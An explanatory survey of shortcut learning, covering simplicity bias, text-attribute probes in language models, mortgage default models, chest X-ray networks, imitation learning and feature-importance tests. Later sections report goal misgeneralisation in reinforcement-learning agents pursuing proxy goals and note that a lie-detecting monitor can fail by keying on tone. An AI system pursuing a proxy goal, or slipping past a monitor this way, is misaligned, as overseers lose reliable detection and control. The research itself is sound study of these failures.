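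Researchers used photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than the best classifier's would have. Accuracy on these birds rose when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

### The description-length account

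Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to sending a message. Suppose two people have the same images but only one has the labels. To send the labels in as few bits as possible, that person can state a rule for predicting them and then send corrections for its errors. A complicated rule takes longer to state but may leave fewer errors. The researchers propose that a network learns whichever rule makes the whole message shortest.

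If a rule takes L bits to state and gives the correct label a probability of p, the expected length of the message for N examples is

L + N × (average of −log₂ p).

The penalty for a rule's complexity is fixed, while the penalty for its errors grows with the number of examples. As the data set grows, the rule with the lowest total penalty can therefore change from a simple, inaccurate one to a complicated, accurate one.

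Suppose that an image's colour predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and the digit in it always does. Specifying the labels then takes an extra 0.81 bits per example with the colour rule and none with the digit rule. If the colour rule takes 50 bits to state and the digit rule 2,000, the total for n examples is 50 + 0.81n bits with the colour rule and 2,000 bits with the digit rule.

| Training examples | Colour rule, total bits | Digit rule, total bits |
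|---|---|---|
| 100 | 131 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 861 | 2,000 |
| 2,400 | 1,997 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 8,163 | 2,000 |

The network should switch from relying on colour to relying on the digit at about 2,400 examples. In general, the number of examples needed is the extra bits it takes to describe the more complicated rule, divided by the bits that rule saves per example. If the proxy predicts every training label correctly, using the core input saves no bits, so the network will not switch however much of this data it is trained on.

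### When more data helps and when it hurts

Marty and colleagues tested the account in two scenarios, both versions of the coloured-digit task from the gradient starvation experiments.

In Scenario A, the digit always determined the label, and the colour matched the label 75% of the time. The networks relied on colour when they were trained on few examples and on the digit when they were trained on many, so more data made them more robust.

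In Scenario B, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit could predict at most 85% of them. Half the images came from each of two sources, and the relation between colour and label was reversed between the sources, so colour alone couldn't predict the label. But each image also had a watermark, a column of pixels with one of 50 random patterns for its source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the source, and the source and colour together determined every label, including the flipped ones.

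The digit rule leaves a loss of about 0.61 bits per example, which the watermark rule can remove. With enough data, this saving makes it worthwhile to memorise the watermark patterns. The networks' reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then declined as they relied more on the watermarks. Beyond that peak, more data made them less suited to images with new patterns. Similarly, unlimited data did not protect the regression with a noisy core input in example A.

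When a task has both a simple shortcut and a complicated one, the network relies on the simple shortcut if the dataset is small, the core input if it is medium-sized, and the complicated shortcut if it is large.

### Predicted and observed switching points

To calculate a switching point, the researchers needed the number of bits required to encode each rule. They trained networks on increasingly large datasets in which only one input was informative. At each size, they measured how much worse the network predicted the next batch of labels than a fully trained network would. The sum of these differences is the estimated number of bits, so an input is simple if the network learns to use it from few examples.

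They then trained networks on the complete data and recorded the size at which reliance switched. They measured reliance on an input by how much accuracy fell when they shuffled that input among the test images. Across settings with different amounts of noise and numbers of watermark patterns, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close in value. The account predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks switched gradually, using both inputs for a while.

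The predictions match the results impressively well, but they came from training the same kind of network on each input separately. The experiment therefore shows that how fast a network learns to use each input alone predicts which one it relies on when the inputs are available together. It does not show that we could make this prediction from the data without training a network. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and the task had only three clearly separate inputs. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks usually have many partly predictive inputs that interact.

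### Testing the explanations against each other

The amplification experiments suggest that boundary simplicity is not a complete explanation. Making an input larger changed which input the networks relied on, even though it doesn't change the number of pieces in the input's boundary. Availability covers both kinds of result, since an input can be hard to extract because it is small or needs a complicated boundary.

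On the description-length account, the preference should also depend on the amount of data, and an experiment by Paren supports this. Each of his inputs was a group of binary digits, and its signal was whether a hidden half of the group contained an odd or even number of ones. Longer groups are harder to learn, so he could set availability and predictivity separately. With two such inputs and at least 80,000 examples, both of his network types used the more predictive input in every combination he tried. With less data, they did not always do so.

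The account may also explain why the networks in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment chose the less accurate input. With inputs that are 80% and 90% predictive, encoding the labels takes 0.72 and 0.47 bits per example, so the harder, more accurate input would have saved only about 65 bits over 256 examples. In principle, specifying two digits out of 16 takes about seven bits, which would make the hard rule well worth learning. The relevant measure must therefore be the number of bits it takes to specify the rule for a particular network, and this was apparently far higher.

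The noisy input of Shah and colleagues may be only an apparent counterexample, even though the training set was large enough for the networks to learn the banded inputs alone. A banded input provides one bit of information about each example's label on its own, but it adds an average of only 0.1 bits alongside the simple input, which leaves just 10% of the examples ambiguous. By this calculation, the networks would need about ten times as much data to switch to a banded input. Repeating the experiment with larger training sets would test this prediction.

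Training can also fail to find the simplest rule, which none of this allows for. In Paren's experiments, more data could make a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, less accurate. He trained transformers for 10,000 steps on a single input with 18 digits. Accuracy on new examples was 75.7% with 8,000 training examples but 50.1% with 80,000. The network had not even fitted the larger training set, on which its accuracy was only 50.6%. When he increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, accuracy on new examples with the larger set rose to 100%.

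The type of network also mattered. Paren combined five easy inputs, each right 60% of the time, with a harder one that was always right. Plain multi-layer networks learned the harder input better when every training example was new than when they trained on a fixed set of 8,000, but transformers often learned it worse. Across his experiments, transformers handled noisy inputs better than plain networks did, and complicated inputs worse. He did not match the two types in size or training settings, so the difference may not come from their design alone.

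The number of examples used in each training step, called the batch size, can change which input a network relies on, even when the data and the network stay the same. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that a network trained on coloured digits learned colour first and the digits later. Smaller batches weakened its reliance on colour, and random noise in the images strengthened it. Their theory explains the batch effect by assuming that separate parts of the network handle the core input (here, the digit) and the shortcut (colour), which may not hold in practice.

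### Shading and fine texture

Most of these experiments used inputs the researchers had constructed, but the networks that Şirin and colleagues trained on tissue samples, fabrics and terrain relied on shading already in the images.

Şirin and colleagues measured reliance by removing one frequency component at a time from the test images and recording the loss of accuracy. The lowest-frequency component accounted for 28% of the loss on terrain photographs. Its share rose to 41% when they halved the width and height of the images, and to 47% when they halved both again, because shrinking an image removes fine detail.

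The networks relied mainly on low frequencies, so artificial fog, which mostly alters those frequencies, lowered their accuracy by up to 70%. A slight blur made little difference because it removes fine detail, which the networks hardly used.

Explanations based on availability and on description length both fit these results. Fine detail accounts for only a small part of the variation in pixel values, so the low-frequency components are already stronger in the input. There are also few of them, whereas fine texture consists of many small patterns that take longer to learn. The fabric networks relied on the shortcut even with 245,000 training images, so a large data set does not guarantee that a network will switch away from it.

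For satellite images and photographs of galaxies, removing the low components lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1% but raised accuracy on artificially damaged images by 3% to 7%. The low components carried useful information, but relying on them heavily was still risky.

Marty and colleagues suggest that *pretraining*, in which a network first learns from a large general collection of data, could make complicated rules easier to learn. The evidence from texture tasks is mixed. Şirin and colleagues froze several pretrained models and trained only a new output layer for each. On terrain photographs, DINOv2, with 86 million weights, still gained 1.5% when the low components were removed. The much larger DINOv3 gained nothing, which suggests that it had largely overcome the shortcut. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, lost accuracy sharply because it depended on the low components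 and could not make up for their loss.

Removing the shortcut sometimes improved accuracy with fewer resources than using a larger model. On tissue images, it raised the accuracy of a network with 25 million weights from 84% to 88%. A specialised model with 300 million weights reached 90%, but another of about the same size reached only 82%.

### Text attributes in language models

In 2026, researchers ran a similar competition between attributes of text. They chose 37 attributes with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and false or accurate. For each pair of attributes, they trained a classifier to distinguish two combinations that differed in both attributes, such as Spanish code and English prose. They then tested it on the other two combinations, Spanish prose and English code, to see which attribute it followed. They repeated this with the training and test combinations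 swapped, which made 1,326 contests across the 663 pairs they could build.

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The researchers *fine-tuned* the model, continuing its training so that it output the label itself. They also trained *probes*, simple linear classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input and leave the model unchanged. The main type of probe used activations averaged over a whole passage.

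An attribute's *feature strength* is a rating much like a chess player's. The difference between two attributes' ratings predicts how strongly a classifier will favour one over the other. Ratings calculated without a given pair predicted which of its two attributes the classifier would favour with 92.4% accuracy for fine-tuned classifiers and 96.5% for probes.

For probes, a short calculation explains why ratings work. Suppose that one attribute shifts the average activations by a vector a and the other by a vector b. The training classes then differ by a + b, and a heavily penalised probe looks in roughly that direction. On a passage where the attributes conflict, the shift is a − b, and the probe's score is

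(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|².

The attribute that changes the activations more wins, as with amplified inputs. Measured activation differences did predict the probe ratings well.

The probe results were a poorer guide to the fine-tuned classifiers. For instance, an unusual word inserted once hardly changes the average over a passage, but fine-tuning can teach the model to look for it. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.63, so probes don't reliably show what a fine-tuned model will learn.

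Language and *leetspeak* (replacing letters with digits throughout a text) were among the strongest attributes, while lying, harmful advice and *sycophancy* (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. One classifier trained on emotional lies and neutral truths gave an unemotional passage about tides the label for neutral truths, although every sentence in it was false. A monitor meant to detect lies could fail the same way if the lies in its training data also differ from the truths in tone.

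Naming the intended attribute in the instructions made fine-tuned classifiers rely on it more in most cases, including most of those where they had favored a different attribute. However, they relied less on some very strong attributes when the instructions named them. Naming the attribute hardly affected the probes, so the instruction changed the model's answer much more than its representation of the passage.

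Counterexamples also moved classifiers towards the weaker attribute, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. The description-length account predicts roughly this, because correcting ten exceptions to a rule takes about 81 bits among 1,000 examples and about 114 among 10,000. Diluting the exceptions tenfold therefore doesn't reduce the pressure to learn a better rule.

A single rating per attribute does not explain every result. A classifier trained on confident, happy text and hesitant, sad text learned to rely on mood. When the researchers swapped the pairing, so that the confident text was sad and the hesitant text was happy, the classifier learned to rely on confidence instead, and they could not find out why. When two attributes had nearly equal ratings, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave almost every passage the same label.

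Larger models had similar preferences. In a model with 27 billion weights, the safety-related attributes, especially harmful advice, became stronger under fine-tuning, and naming worked even for lying. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared versions of the language model Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three learned accidental correlations from these examples, such as giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model followed these patterns most consistently, but the study found no clear trend with size.

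In the ratings study, AI tools carried out most of the experiments under human direction, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but put the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. They are most concerned about the passages, which one language model wrote and another checked. Accurate predictions for the left-out pairs don't settle that concern, because the passages for those pairs were written and checked the same way.

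## Documented failures after the relationships changed

Models of mortgage default, networks that read chest X-rays, and systems that learned to drive or to play a game have all failed after the relationships between their inputs changed. In each case it is fairly clear what had kept the inputs related and what broke the relationship, but harder to tell how much of the failure this change explains, because other things often changed at the same time.

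### Mortgage default models

A lender considering a mortgage application can use two kinds of information. *Hard information* is anything it can document, such as a credit score or the ratio of the loan to the value of the house. *Soft information* is anything it can't prove to an outsider, such as a loan officer's impression that the applicant may soon lose their job or that an appraiser has overvalued the house. Statistical models of mortgage default use only hard information.

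When lenders expected to keep most of their loans, they had good reason to collect soft information and turn away applicants who looked risky. An approved borrower's credit score therefore also implied that the borrower had met some standard the data did not record. For example, 100 applicants might have the same score, with 80 of them having a 5% chance of default and the other 20 a 50% chance. If a lender interviews them all and rejects the 20, it will see a default rate of 5%, and a model fitted to its loans will learn that this score means 5%. If the lender stops interviewing and approves everyone, the rate rises to 14%, although the model's inputs look the same.

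*Securitisation*, the practice of pooling loans and selling them to investors, gives lenders a reason to stop collecting soft information. The investors bear the losses, and they pay no more for a loan whose lender collected this information because they can't verify it. Rajan, Seru and Vig argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009) that this incentive weakened screening in the American subprime market, which serves borrowers with poor credit, as securitisation grew after 2000. Rajan said in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* (2009) that the same hard information "can mean something very different across these two worlds".

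The argument is an instance of the *Lucas critique*, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in 1976. A statistical relation estimated from past data depends partly on how people responded to the incentives of the time. When a new policy or a new market changes those incentives, people behave differently and the relation may no longer hold, even if it fitted the past data well.

Interest rates suggest that lenders came to use less soft information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in rates on new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same credit score also shrank, by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600 and 2.5% a year for higher scores.

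Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. It predicted too few defaults for every year from 2001 to 2006. It predicted that about 6% of the loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. The table gives the average shortfall for 2005 and 2006, in percentage points.

| Model | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
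|---|---|---|
| Fitted to loans from 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted to all loans up to the previous year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices as an extra input | 4.9 | 6.1 |

The model in the last row was given the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. Falling prices therefore explain about half of the error that remained after refitting. They can't explain the errors for loans made between 2001 and 2004, because national house prices did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007.

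As the argument implies, the errors also grew as credit scores fell and as loan-to-value ratios rose, and from 2003 they were larger for loans with little documentation of the borrower's income. Lenders made well-documented and poorly documented loans in much the same areas, so local house prices probably don't account for that difference. As a check, Rajan and colleagues used data from the years just before to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was still limited, and the average error was close to zero.

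Later work casts doubt on securitisation as the general cause. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested default models on mortgages from 2004 to 2016, well past the collapse of private securitisation around 2008. Both logistic regressions and machine-learning models still quickly became inaccurate when applied to loans from other years. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to changes in how the inputs relate to the later events that trigger default. Training on loans from mixed economic conditions made logistic regression more stable but did little for random forests.

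Both explanations may be right for the early 2000s. There is strong evidence that the same inputs came to mean something different, but only moderate evidence that weaker screening was the reason, because the earlier study compared securitised loans from different years and much else in the housing market changed in that time.

Unlike income in the earlier lender example, soft information was never an input to these models, so the failure did not come from an undertrained weight. The interest rate did carry some soft information indirectly when lenders set it partly by their impressions of the borrower. In the journal version of the study, also called *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) report that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased.

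More years of loan data would not have helped either. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history can make predictions worse, because it mixes loans made under different incentives.

### Chest X-ray classifiers

Pneumonia changes how the lungs look in an X-ray, but the rest of the image can also indicate how likely the disease is. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network on X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai in New York, then tested it on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

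Pneumonia appeared in the labels of 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software used for these images was also more likely to call a given case positive. Anything that identified the hospital therefore helped predict the label.

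A network trained to identify which of the two hospital systems an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each. It relied heavily on the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most other regions of an image were also enough on their own to identify the system.

The table gives the AUC of three pneumonia networks on new images.

| Training images | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both together | Indiana |
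|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those systems, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Most of the drop comes from an inflated starting figure rather than a failure at the new hospital. In the combined test set, roughly three quarters of the pairs used to calculate AUC consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

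When all the patients come from one hospital system, its marks can't separate them in this way. Tested on each system separately, the jointly trained network scored 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as networks trained on each system alone, and it did better than either of them in Indiana. Its score of 0.931 poorly predicted its performance elsewhere, but these figures do not show that the hospital marks made it worse at detecting pneumonia.

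A further experiment gives better evidence of that. Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital system and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
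| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the label, the better the networks did on the hospital systems they had trained on and the worse they did in Indiana. Gradient starvation would produce this pattern. The link between the hospital marks and the inflated internal scores is well supported, because the experiment changed little else. The drop in Indiana is less certain, because that test set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the scores of 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

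The same problem can occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. New scanners could break this redundancy even if the patients stayed the same.

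Similar doubts arose over networks for detecting COVID-19. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most published studies took their X-rays of people without COVID-19 from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a network could have scored well by telling adults from children. This is a warning about the data, not a measured failure. A simple remedy is to test the networks on adults without the disease.

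The proxy can also be a result of the diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so the tube is visible in many X-rays of the condition. Zech and colleagues warn that a network might learn to detect the tube and then miss the condition in untreated emergency patients.

### Driving by imitation

A network that learns to drive can fail in the same way. In *imitation learning*, the method Pomerleau used for ALVINN, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera image includes the dashboard, a network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. It would then brake only when the light was already on. The paper uses the term *causal confusion* for failures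 in which an imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions instead of on what causes them.

Few cars put such a light in view of the camera, but nearly all driving data reveals what the driver was just doing. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the resulting failure the *copycat problem* and illustrate it with a car at a red light:

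1. In the demonstrations, the expert brakes for as long as the light is red, then accelerates when it turns green and continues to accelerate.
2. The expert's previous action therefore predicts the next one at every step except the moment of change. Two successive images are enough to recover the previous action.
3. A network that simply repeats the previous action makes one mistake per stop. In a demonstration of 100 steps, it is right 99% of the time, and it does equally well on demonstrations held back from training.
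4. Once the network drives, the previous action is its own. It brakes at the red light, the next images show a stationary car, and it brakes again.
5. When the light turns green, an expert would react to it, and that reaction would become the next action to copy. The network has learned almost nothing from the light, so it goes on braking indefinitely.

The driver's past actions and the view of the road were redundant because the driver chose those actions while watching the road. The redundancy disappears as soon as the network starts driving, even on the same streets in the same weather.

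*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) explains when a network is most likely to copy the expert's previous action. Copying causes less error when the expert changes action less often. A network also gains less from learning the correct rule when that rule is harder to learn, for example because the demonstrations are noisy. The paper states that this argument is not fully rigorous.

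De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by training identical networks on the same demonstrations of simple control tasks and Atari games, with or without the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks that received it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

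De Haan and colleagues reproduce a driving study by other researchers that had the same outcome. Its networks drove in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with or without a record of the car's recent path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

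The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the difference in collisions is less certain than the others. Even so, anyone who chose the network with the lower error on held-out demonstrations would have chosen the one that drove worse.

Wen and colleagues looked for direct signs of copying in six simulated robot tasks. They measured how accurately a separate network could predict each action from the previous nine, both for the expert and for an imitator that saw the last two observations. The imitators' actions were easier to predict in every task. The prediction error was about 38 times smaller for the imitator than for the expert on a humanoid, and about three times smaller on HalfCheetah, a running robot. Imitators that repeated themselves more tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some of the running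 robots never started to move.

A single speed reading can cause the same failure. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes networks trained to drive in a simulated town from one camera image and the car's current speed. A car stopped at a light stays still for most of the wait, so a speed of zero predicts that the driver will not accelerate. The trained networks often stopped unnecessarily and had trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the *inertia problem*. They could not simply remove the speed reading, because a network needs it to judge whether to accelerate or brake.

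The researchers trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of trips that failed because the car would not move rose with the number of hours. The extra hours mostly added ordinary driving, in which speed was a good predictor, and relatively few new situations. In most conditions, the networks trained on 10 hours performed best.

Another version of the network was also trained to estimate the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to extract visual signs of when a car should be moving. In a new town and new weather, the share of successful trips rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still failed to move. The improvement suggests that relying on measured speed caused some of the failures, although the extra task may have helped in other ways.

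*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes these failures to feedback rather than causal confusion. On this account, an imitator's own actions lead it into situations that the demonstrations do not cover. The experiments with the added input suggest that both contribute. Both networks in each pair were exposed to feedback from their own decisions, but the one that also received the previous action did worse, so feedback alone can't explain the difference. Without feedback, though, copying the previous action would have done no harm.

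Researchers disagree about what to call the problem but have still looked for remedies, and each remedy has worked only on the version it was designed for. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the whole family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning". It describes a new version in robots, where a small network learns to correct the actions of a larger base model. The label is the operator's action minus the base model's action, and the base action is also an input. The small network can reproduce that part of the label exactly by copying the input, so no amount of data removes the shortcut.

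### Game-playing agents

In *reinforcement learning*, a system called an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward, without an expert to copy. Redundancy in the training data can make it unclear what the agent has learned here too. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a computer game in which the player starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward. In all 100,000 training levels it lay at the far right, against a wall, so reaching the coin and going right required the same actions.

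After training the agent, the researchers moved the coin to a random place in each level. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them in a way that fits a different goal from the one its reward defined. They contrast this with a loss of ability, as when an agent gets stuck or dies. To meet their formal test, the agent must earn little reward, and its behaviour must be more probable under some goal than under a fixed set of reactions with no goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the wrong square was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. The definition concerns behaviour and does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

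The agent still collected some coins, because a randomly placed coin often lies in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them. An untrained player that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and pits better. When it missed a coin, it sometimes jumped against the end wall until time ran out, with the coin still visible behind it.

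Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent with their company's own method, which asked a person to choose between two possible goals. This agent scored higher, collecting the coin in 71.7% of the levels.

The evidence that the coin's fixed position caused the failure is the strongest of any case here, because the researchers controlled the levels and could restore or remove the redundancy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. In a similar maze game, where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese's position in training varied across quite a large area around that corner.

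Which proxy the agent learned is less obvious, since the coin was always both at the right and beside a wall. To separate the two, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so its actions followed "go right" and not "go to the wall". But the part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different proxy from the same levels, since it gave its highest values just before the wall and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them.

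In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which matches the preference for colour in image-recognition networks. Neither choice is wrong in itself, because following either colour or shape would have earned the reward during training.

Some redundancies hold only while a resource is scarce. In one game, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good stand-in for opening chests. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent no longer needed every key, but it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

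Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They showed Gopher, an early large language model with 280 billion weights, ten dialogues in which a computer works out sums such as x + y − 3. Each sum had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before it answered. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first asked "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known. The examples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking something before answering. Gopher is much weaker than current language models, so this result shows that such a mistake can happen but not how common it is now.

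### New settings, feedback and people's responses

In these cases, the relationships changed for reasons outside the model. Researchers moved the coin, the Indiana X-rays came from a different hospital, the ditch changed sides when ALVINN turned round, and the climate can change after a species distribution model is fitted. These changes would have happened whether or not anyone used the model. A sample from the new setting is therefore enough to measure in advance how much worse the model will perform, and an error on one patient's X-ray does not make an error on the next patient's more likely.

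When the model's own actions break the redundancy, no amount of recorded data can contain the break. A thousand more hours of an expert driving through intersections would still show a car that starts when the light turns green. The errors also reinforce themselves, because each unnecessary moment of braking produces another image of a stationary car, which leads the model to keep braking. A model with a 1% error rate on held-out data can therefore fail at the first light on every trip.

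An agent's own success can also break the redundancy. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world where monsters chased it and shields destroyed the monsters. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step test games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included time without monsters, switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

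In another of their experiments, the agent kept learning while it acted. It received a reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While it was unskilled, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared almost all the trees and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where the trees could die out, it destroyed them all and could not recover.

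The mortgage default models failed because their use changed how lenders behaved, although the models did not themselves make any borrower less creditworthy. Investors and rating agencies relied on models that used only hard information, which helped to create a market in which lenders could sell loans without collecting other information. The lenders' response then undermined the relation that the models depended on. Testing a model in another city would not reveal this kind of break if lenders there had not yet changed their behaviour.

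Such a break also takes longer to detect in lending than in driving. If a car fails to move at a green light, the fault is obvious within seconds, but lenders can't fully check a model that predicts defaults over two years until two years after they make the loans. By the time they knew how the loans of 2004 had turned out, they had already made most of the loans of 2005 and 2006, on which the errors were even larger.

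## How to find out whether a model depends on a redundancy

Most of the failures in the previous section became visible only after the relationships had changed. Developers can look for the weakness earlier, but some of the usual methods make the input they will need later look worthless.

### Removing one input at a time

The simplest way to measure an input's importance is to remove it, refit the model and see how much the error rises. This *leave-one-out* test fails when one input duplicates another. If the label equals x₁ and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, removing either one leaves the error at 0, but removing both raises it to 1.

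The test is also misleading in example A, where the core input x₁ is noisy and the proxy x₂ is precise. Removing x₁ raises the error only from 0.0095 to 0.0099, although x₁ is the only usable input after the break. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) calls this effect correlation bias and proposes estimating what the score would be if the input were independent of the others. *Feature Importance* (2023) reports that this estimate is impossible for an input perfectly correlated with the rest. In example A, the corrected score for x₁ would still be only 0.002, because the correction assumes that the label keeps its old relation to the inputs.

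x₁ scores higher on other measures of importance. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares leave-one-out importance with *marginal importance* (the benefit of using an input alone) and *Shapley importance* (an input's average benefit across all orders of adding the inputs). For x₁, the marginal score is 0.8 and the Shapley score is 0.40, compared with 0.0004 for leave-one-out. The marginal score correctly shows that x₁ is a good fallback. But these scores measure the information in the data, and the model trained on both inputs gives x₁ a weight of only 0.04.

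### Pruning and the lost fallback

*Machine Learning* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014) warns that when a model credits two correlated inputs but only one is causal, its predictions can change significantly if the two stop occurring together. A 2016 blog post about the paper, also titled *Machine Learning*, quotes this warning. A longer version of the paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues), adds that many methods credit both inputs equally or even pick the non-causal one. It recommends regularly running leave-one-out tests on every input and removing the unnecessary ones.

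In example A, following that advice would remove x₁. This would raise the error after a break only slightly, from 1.84 to 1.99, but it would matter much more when the developers tried to repair the model. Retraining with x₁ would reduce the error to 0.2, but without it they could do no better than guess the average label, with an error of 1.

A developer can lose a whole group of core inputs this way. In the linear version of the eleven-input data at α = 1, where the label has a variance of 10, removing any one of the ten core inputs raises the error by 0.038. Removing all ten raises it by only 0.040, because the model can use the eleventh input instead, so a developer who considers 0.038 negligible could delete all ten.

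There are still good reasons to prune inputs. Any input can fail, and the team that produces it may change it without warning. Even correcting an input can harm a model that was fitted to the uncorrected values. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that introduces new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its model. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that supplies them, and the predictions fail. Retraining the model without the old numbers beforehand would have prevented this.

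Pruning is right for the product numbers but wrong in example A. Leave-one-out scores don't distinguish the two cases because they measure only how useful each input was under the old correlations. Before deleting an input, developers need to judge which of the correlated inputs will keep its meaning. They should also delete one input at a time and then repeat the tests, since each member of a duplicate pair looks unnecessary while the other is present. If a core input costs too much to keep in the model, continuing to record it at least lets developers retrain later.

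### Shuffling an input

*Permutation importance* is the rise in error after shuffling one input's values among the test cases. Several of the earlier network experiments used this method, which tests the trained model without refitting it. Hooker and Mentch (2019) show in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that for a least-squares regression, the expected rise is twice the squared weight times the input's variance. In example A, this is 1.83 for x₂ and 0.004 for x₁.

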